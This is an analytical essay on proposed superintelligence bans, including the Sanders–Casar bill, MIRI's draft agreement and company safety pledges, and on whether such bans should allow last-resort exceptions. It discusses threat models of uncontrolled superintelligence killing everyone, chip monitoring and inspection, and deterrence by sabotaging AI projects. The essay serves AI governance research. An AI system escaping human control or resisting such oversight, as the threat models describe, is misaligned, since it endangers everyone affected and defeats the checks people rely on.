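Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, and it remains in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill would permanently prohibit anyone from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence. It would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules.

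Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence seems to have narrowed. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which might cover some existing systems. In the announcement reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the AI has to exceed human abilities across most domains. Both versions also include any system capable of disempowering humanity. A narrower definition can partly serve as an exception, because developers may continue to work on whatever falls outside it.

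The sponsors mention no exemption for research, defence or emergencies in either document. They describe a ban on any "person or entity", but American courts presume that "person" in a statute excludes the federal government. Whether the Pentagon could build a superintelligence would therefore depend on how the bill defines its terms. ControlAI's draft avoids that doubt by expressly binding the Crown.

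The sponsors also do not make the American ban depend on what other countries do. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Sanders and Casar propose to deal with foreign projects through international agreements and export controls. If those failed, Congress would have to either repeal the ban or keep it while a rival continued.

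### Company promises that depend on rivals

Three AI companies have also pledged to halt or delay work if their models outgrow their safeguards. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, lists the pledges, which Anthropic made in 2023 and Meta and OpenAI made in 2025.

Anthropic's policy contained something close to a last-resort exception from the start, in 2023. It envisaged loosening the company's restrictions if a reckless actor, such as a rogue state, was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. The company would first consult governments and would explain its decision publicly as far as possible. A 2024 version required less of an emergency. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection.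 In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

OpenAI included a similar clause in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. It said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

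Such clauses resemble the old reservations to the Geneva Protocol, which released a state from the ban on gas if its enemy used gas first. The companies reason that if a rival is going to build a dangerous system anyway, a careful company that stops will prevent little of the danger and lose its influence over what happens next. That may be true of one company, but every company can reason the same way. Suppose three companies are within three months of each other and each considers six months a significant lead. None would pause, even if all three would prefer that everyone paused.

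A treaty is supposed to solve this problem by giving each party some assurance that the others have stopped too. The company clauses are therefore weak evidence that a treaty with inspections would need the same exception. They are better evidence of how an exception can grow when one organization writes the rule, judges whether it applies and can rewrite it. Anthropic's exception first applied to an imminent catastrophe, but within three years it covered the ordinary situation of having close competitors. Treaty parties could not change their obligations so easily, although a self-judging clause would let each party interpret the same words more and more broadly.

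| Text | What it prohibits | Exceptions | Who judges | Exit or end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement (2025) | Superintelligence, large training runs and some research | Specialized runs, such as medical ones | Technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto | 12 months' notice and loss of the capacity to build |
| Draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Much the same | Activities considered safe, even above the training limit | Director and two-thirds of a 15-member council | 12 months' notice, a threat to supreme interests and surrender or disabling of chips |
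| Public statement (October 2025) | Developing superintelligence | None | Nobody named | Ends with scientific consensus and public support |
| ControlAI's draft British bill (2026) | Superintelligence and work that brings it closer | None for research or emergencies, but a defence for innocent involvement | Courts | Repeal by Parliament |
| Sanders and Casar's American bill (2026) | Superintelligence permanently, other advanced AI for a time | None in the sponsors' summaries | New federal department and courts | Repeal by Congress; the pause ends once rules exist |
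| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Work on dangerous systems without required safeguards | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | OpenAI can rewrite it |
| Anthropic's policy (2026) | Continuing without adequate safeguards when it has a significant lead | No pause without such a lead | Anthropic | Anthropic can rewrite it |

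## Whether a last-resort exception makes sense for AI development

None of the proposed AI bans lets a threatened country build superintelligence, but governments could ask for that right if they ever negotiated a ban. A government might want to build superintelligence because a rival was about to, or because it thought only superintelligence could prevent some other disaster. It might instead want permission to attack a country that was building superintelligence, which MIRI's draft agreement already allows.

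### Building because a rival is about to

In the nuclear example, the invaded state's bomb could stop the army destroying it. It is much less clear that a second superintelligence would protect anyone from the first. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, considers this an important difference between AI and nuclear weapons. A bomb gives its owner an advantage over enemies, but a superintelligence that doesn't pursue its makers' goals would kill its makers along with everyone else.

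*Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls AI development "a race to suicide". It points out that even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, has not used them, because its leaders don't want to die. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can control a superintelligence built with anything like present methods.
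2. An uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone, including the people who built it.
3. Building one would therefore not protect a country from a rival's.
4. Self-defence covers only acts that have some chance of protecting the defender.

If this is right, an exception for countries with dangerous rivals would never apply, because building advanced AI is never a way to escape the danger. But a government that rejected the first step of the argument could still claim the exception and endanger everyone.

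One reply is that a careful country might control its own system even if a reckless rival could not. According to the same page, some government might gamble if it saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, but the evidence does not support such odds. Nobody has built a superintelligence, however, so a government would have to rely on experts who disagree.

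An example with invented numbers shows what the decision depends on. Suppose a government gives 100 points to keeping its country independent, 40 to living under a rival that controls a superintelligence, and 0 to everyone dying. It thinks the rival has a 50 percent chance of controlling the system the rival builds. If the government builds one too, both systems might end up running, and either would kill everyone if it was out of control. Or the government might finish first and use its system to stop the rival's. The table gives the expected points, with the chance that everyone dies in brackets.

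| Chance that the rival would finish | Government's own chance of control | Hold back | Build, and both systems run | Build first and stop the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 20 (50%) | 15 (85%) | 30 (70%) |
| 100% | 70% | 20 (50%) | 35 (65%) | 70 (30%) |
| 50% | 30% | 60 (25%) | 22.5 (77.5%) | 30 (70%) |
| 50% | 70% | 60 (25%) | 52.5 (47.5%) | 70 (30%) |

In the top row, for example, people survive two running systems only if both are under control, which has a 15 percent chance (0.3 × 0.5). When the rival is certain to finish and both systems would run, building is better for the government only if its chance of controlling its own system is above 40 percent.

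Building scores higher than holding back in four of the eight comparisons. In three of those four, building also raises the chance that everyone dies. A government may think that risk worth taking to avoid domination, but the other parties to the treaty would share the risk and gain little from that country's independence. They would have good reason to refuse the exception even if that government's calculations were correct.

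A government that starts building advanced AI because its rival is six months from finishing also probably wouldn't be able to control it, since it would have to hurry and would be tempted to cut safety research first. The emergency therefore lowers the chance of control, which the case for building depends on. Governments are also likely to think they are more careful than their rivals. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has explained his own part in the race by saying that it would happen without him. A person can sincerely believe that about almost any race, and by joining he gives others more reason to believe it too.

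### Chips, staff and stored models

A last-resort exception for AI, like one for nuclear weapons, would be usable only if a government could finish developing the system before the danger arrived, and safe only if others had time to stop a government that was cheating. How long development would take depends mainly on the government's chips, trained staff and stored models.

Chips are the hardest of these to replace. Under MIRI's agreement, members keep their chips in monitored buildings, so a country with large data centres could send the inspectors home and start work. Suppose it would then need 10 months to finish, while a country without such data centres would need eight years. With 12 months' warning of a rival's project, only the first country could use the exception in time, and with six months' warning neither could.

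Staff are scarce too. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and think that probably hundreds of them are critical to the most advanced work. In a 2025 interview, David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI lab, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model.

A stored model is much easier to keep. A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A government could keep a copy of its best models in a safe after promising to delete them.

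The exception would therefore mostly serve the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only those two stopped, the next closest developer would need a couple of years to catch up. Each is also the rival the other fears most, so a right to respond to a rival's project would apply mainly between these two countries, and the agreement depends on their restraint.

Other governments could notice an open breach faster than with nuclear weapons, because inspectors would already be on site. But to keep the exception usable, each country would want a team of researchers with up-to-date skills, and the agreement bans the research they would need to do to maintain those skills.

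MIRI's commentary suggests ways to reduce these head starts. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently shut off the other's chips. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working, or the most important data centres could be located in third countries that would seize them if the country that owned them left the treaty. The draft doesn't require any of these measures. Each would make the ban harder to break, but would also make an emergency right to build almost useless, so negotiators would have to choose between such measures and that right.

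### How much warning, and how often it would be false

Large AI projects are fairly easy to find. Scher says that an H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of these chips uses as much as a town. He is less sure that smaller data centres can be found, and he calls the ban on research one of the plan's weak points because it is hard to verify.

Sudden advances make this worse. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about seven. That is roughly two years of ordinary progress at once. A secret project that made a similar discovery might need few chips and give almost no warning. The exception would be hardest to use against such a project, even though the project would seem to be the strongest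 reason for having it.

Many warnings would also be wrong. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance in any year that a rival is running a secret project. Suppose also that intelligence agencies detect a real project 80 percent of the time, but raise a false alarm in 5 percent of the years when there is none. Over 1,000 years there would be 16 true alarms and 49 false ones, so only about a quarter of alarms would be true. If governments could start building after an alarm, they would usually be responding to a project that didn't exist.

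Inspections would make alarms much more reliable. If inspectors cleared nine out of ten innocent suspects and never cleared a guilty one, about 77 percent of the remaining alarms would be true. In the earlier example, the case for building is strongest when the government would finish first and has a 70 percent chance of control. Building is then worth 70 points. Holding back is worth about 80 points after an uninspected alarm, but only 39 after an inspection that fails to clear the rival. Both figures for holding back assume that every real project would succeed if nobody stopped it.

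By then, however, the other parties would have evidence they could use to stop the project, and stopping it would be much safer than starting another. Under MIRI's agreement, a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Executive Council ordering an inspection. But the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own sites. The accuser would then have to rely on its spies, and the veto would be weak evidence of a violation, because governments also keep inspectors out to protect ordinary military secrets.

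### Building to prevent another disaster

Supporters of a ban usually compare the risk of superintelligence with the status quo. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objects that the status quo is also deadly, since about 170,000 people die every day. A superintelligence under human control might cure diseases, reverse ageing and protect people from other dangers, such as engineered plagues. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a risky operation.

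His simplest model assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that launching it kills everyone. Launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would fall to about 33 percent.

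Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research gradually reduces the risk. In most versions of the model the best delay is a few years at most, but it is longer when the initial risk is very high and research is slow, or when people care less about the distant future. He often favours moving quickly to a capable system and pausing briefly before its full use. Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. If he is right that nobody can see the edge, a plan to pause at the last moment is hard to carry out.

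Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations to other work. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic in the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence* predicts that people will quote Bostrom's calculation to support acceleration, even though it leaves out almost every moral and practical problem. Bostrom replies that he would not endorse the paper's perspective all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view.

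The heart patient also decides only for himself, but a government that launched a superintelligence would be deciding for everyone, including people who would rather have lived out their 40 years.

Even if Bostrom's numbers are right, they don't support a last-resort exception. Disease and ageing kill people in every country every day, so these deaths don't justify exempting one party at a particular moment. They are a reason to end the ban for everyone once the risk is low enough, which MIRI's agreement already envisages.

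A sudden disaster makes a better case for an exception. Suppose a new disease will kill half of humanity within a year. A superintelligence would find a cure if people could control it, but the chance of control is 30 percent. Launching it would carry a 70 percent chance of killing everyone, so it would kill more people on average than the disease. The chance of control would have to exceed 50 percent for a launch to save lives on average, and the threshold should probably be higher still, because humanity could recover from the disease but not from extinction. A government seeking the exception would also have to show that a specialized medical AI, which the agreement's technical body could authorize, would not be enough.

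If a plague or an asteroid threatened everyone, amending the treaty would seem better than relying on a last-resort exception. All the parties would have a reason to agree quickly, whereas a country that has been invaded can't expect its enemy to agree to an exception. The parties could then build the system together, under inspection, instead of letting one frightened government try alone.

MIRI's draft allows an amendment at any time if the whole Executive Council agrees, so any member could veto one. If a disaster struck China much harder than the United States, or the reverse, the less affected country might prefer to wait. The draft also requires a review conference every three years, which would be too slow for an emergency but could deal with Bostrom's concern about the lives lost while the ban lasts.

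### Using force against a builder

Article XII of MIRI's agreement permits attacks to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it calls "Protective Actions", on the grounds that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every party. A party may act when there is credible evidence that a country or other group, whether or not it is a party, is doing work aimed at superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or imminently intends to.

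A party may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize chips, or bomb the hardware and buildings, but only if the action is necessary, proportionate and a last resort. It should normally try milder steps first, such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, but it may skip these in an emergency or when time is short.

The article also requires a party to minimize harm to civilians "wherever practical" and forbids it from using the action to take territory, change a government or obtain resources. The party must publicly explain the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping it, either when the action begins or as soon as security allows. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the work has ended, once the builder has surrendered or destroyed the relevant equipment, or once the attacker itself decides that the threat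 is over. The other parties promise not to treat a proper action as aggression. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards and can call for sanctions if it was unjustified.

Article XII is a last-resort exception to the rules against using force. It leaves the ban on superintelligence absolute, and it would not fit well with a right to build superintelligence as a last resort. If France started a project because it suspected Russia had one, Article XII would let other parties attack the French project as well.

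The legal argument is weak. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that right arises "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers extend it to an attack that is about to happen. They use a test that arose after British forces destroyed the *Caroline*, an American ship supplying rebels in Canada, in 1837. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

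Training an AI model is not an armed attack, and the people doing it may not intend to harm anyone. Article XII also requires only that the forbidden work be imminent, even if the resulting danger might be years away. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war and that norms will change as governments understand the danger. They may be right, but this is a prediction about future law.

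Writing the permission into a treaty would not make an attack lawful, because Article 103 of the UN Charter gives a state's Charter obligations priority over its other treaties. A country that never joined the treaty, or that withdrew, also hasn't consented to Article XII. The plea of necessity would not excuse an act of aggression, since the ban on aggression is a peremptory norm. The Security Council could lawfully authorize an attack, but the two countries most likely to be the target are permanent members and could veto it.

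Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet computer virus, which the United States and Israel reportedly used to destroy Iranian centrifuges, and the two countries' bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases show that governments sabotage and bomb nuclear facilities, but not that the law allows it. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned it. Scher and colleagues also cite the sanctions on North Korea after it left the NPT, but the Security Council imposed those, whereas Article XII lets a single party act.

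Until the review, each party decides for itself whether the evidence is good enough. A government could easily misuse the clause, because the data centres that train AI also run a rival's banks, factories and armed forces. An enemy would gain from destroying them even if nobody was building a superintelligence. The ban on regime change would not necessarily prevent a mistake or a lie about the evidence. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that later searches did not find.

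The review would probably restrain small countries more than large ones, because the United States or China could apparently veto a finding against itself. A government that believed an accusation was false would also be unlikely to keep a promise not to retaliate.

Scher and colleagues reply that countries would use force against a dangerous project whatever the treaty said. They think a written clause would deter builders more clearly and let the drafters add limits. Dershowitz defended torture warrants in much the same way, and both arguments are open to the doubt that permitting an act can make it more common as well as more orderly. The drafters could reduce that risk by allowing military action only after an inspection or a refusal to allow one. They could also limit a party acting alone to reversible measures, such as cutting off chip supplies, and require a Security Council vote for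 bombing. However, a fast and well-hidden project might then succeed before the Council reached a decision.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that countries could deter each other from building superintelligence without first agreeing to a ban. A country that alone controlled a superintelligence might be able to overpower all its rivals, even those with nuclear weapons, so the rivals would sabotage the project before it finished. They would begin with covert operations, then move on to open cyberattacks and, if necessary, strikes on data centres. Governments that expected this sabotage would not try to build superintelligence. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

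MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, whereas mutual assured destruction, which the name recalls, deters each nuclear power through the other's ability to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that a standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it.

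Several critics doubt that these conditions would last. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), better surveillance could make covert sabotage increasingly difficult. If AI projects also became resistant to cyberattacks, governments could threaten them only with missiles, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* says the scheme assumes a level of AI progress that other countries can detect and interrupt in time. David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's agreement, has argued that superintelligence might follow within days or weeks once AI systems do all the research. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the gap at months or years.

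Iskander Rehman of RAND, an American research institute, and his colleagues raise a different problem. A country loses its project whether it obeys the threat or ignores it and is sabotaged, so the two outcomes are about equally bad. If sabotage works 80 percent of the time, a government that badly wants superintelligence has a one-in-five chance of success if it tries and none if it doesn't. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project from attack would be expensive and slow it down, and that a government that ignored repeated warnings would reveal its intentions and face worse penalties. This is a fair answer if those penalties go beyond the loss of the project, but otherwise a determined government has little reason to stop.

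*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no side would gain by changing only its own) and would make miscalculation more likely. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, also rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he and Oscar Delaney think retaliation would be less reliable and attackers harder to identify. Hendrycks and Khoja say neither problem matters much, because sabotage can stop a project even if nobody knows who did it. But a country that doesn't know who attacked it may blame the wrong enemy.

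AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* is about how hard it is to see what a rival has achieved. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but poor visibility is a bigger problem for a plan that depends on seeing the rival's progress.

Article XII has an advantage over MAIM because it enforces an agreed rule. Hendrycks and his co-authors would treat fully automated AI research as a reason for sabotage, but by then there may be little time to act. MIRI's agreement forbids training runs far smaller than any that seem likely to produce a superintelligence, so other governments should be able to detect a violation earlier. But such a low threshold also prohibits harmless projects, and a government could use a minor violation as an excuse to attack.

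MAIM could start now, since governments already spy on each other and prepare cyberattacks. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it would lead to inspections and enforceable agreements, because countries that fear sabotage would want a safer way to reassure each other. They don't offer it as a permanent substitute for a treaty.

### The argument from Finland's mines

By October 2026, Finland had set aside about €100 million for a million new antipersonnel mines. On 28 October, its president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, held an online meeting with leaders from 29 countries about keeping the most advanced AI under human control. *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026) argues that Stubb's reason for leaving the mine ban creates a problem for his AI campaign. Finland left because Russia had never joined, and a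 country could leave an AI ban for the same reason if a dangerous neighbour was outside it.

The comparison with Finland works if a country believes it could control its own superintelligence. Such a country would fear falling behind as Finland fears facing Russia without mines. It would also want to prepare early. *In Finland's forests, soldiers re-learn how to lay anti-personnel mines* (Rabechault, 2026) reports that Colonel Riku Mikkonen, the Finnish army's inspector of engineering, hopes for a decision on laying mines ideally six months before any fighting. A government that needed years to develop an AI system would have to leave the treaty much earlier than that.

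The comparison fails if nobody can control a superintelligence. A Finnish minefield could slow a Russian army whatever weapons Russia had, but an uncontrolled Finnish superintelligence would not protect Finland from a Russian one. The answer to Zaghloul therefore depends partly on whether governments believe the self-destruction argument. A treaty can't make them believe it, though shared research and joint tests of AI systems might bring their estimates of the danger closer together.

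Controlling the supply of chips is a more practical answer. Mines cost about €100 each and Finland can make them at home, but the most advanced AI chips come from very few places. Scher estimates that about three factories in the world make their essential part. The parties to a ban could refuse to sell chips to an outsider, so a threatened country would have an alternative to building its own system. This would work better against Russia than against China, which makes some of its own chips, and it would hardly work against the United States, whose companies design most of the best ones.

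A ban would therefore need both the United States and China from the start. Unlike the mine treaty's negotiators, its drafters could make it binding only once the main powers have joined. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has such a rule. It requires 44 named countries to ratify the treaty, which has never entered into force because several have not.
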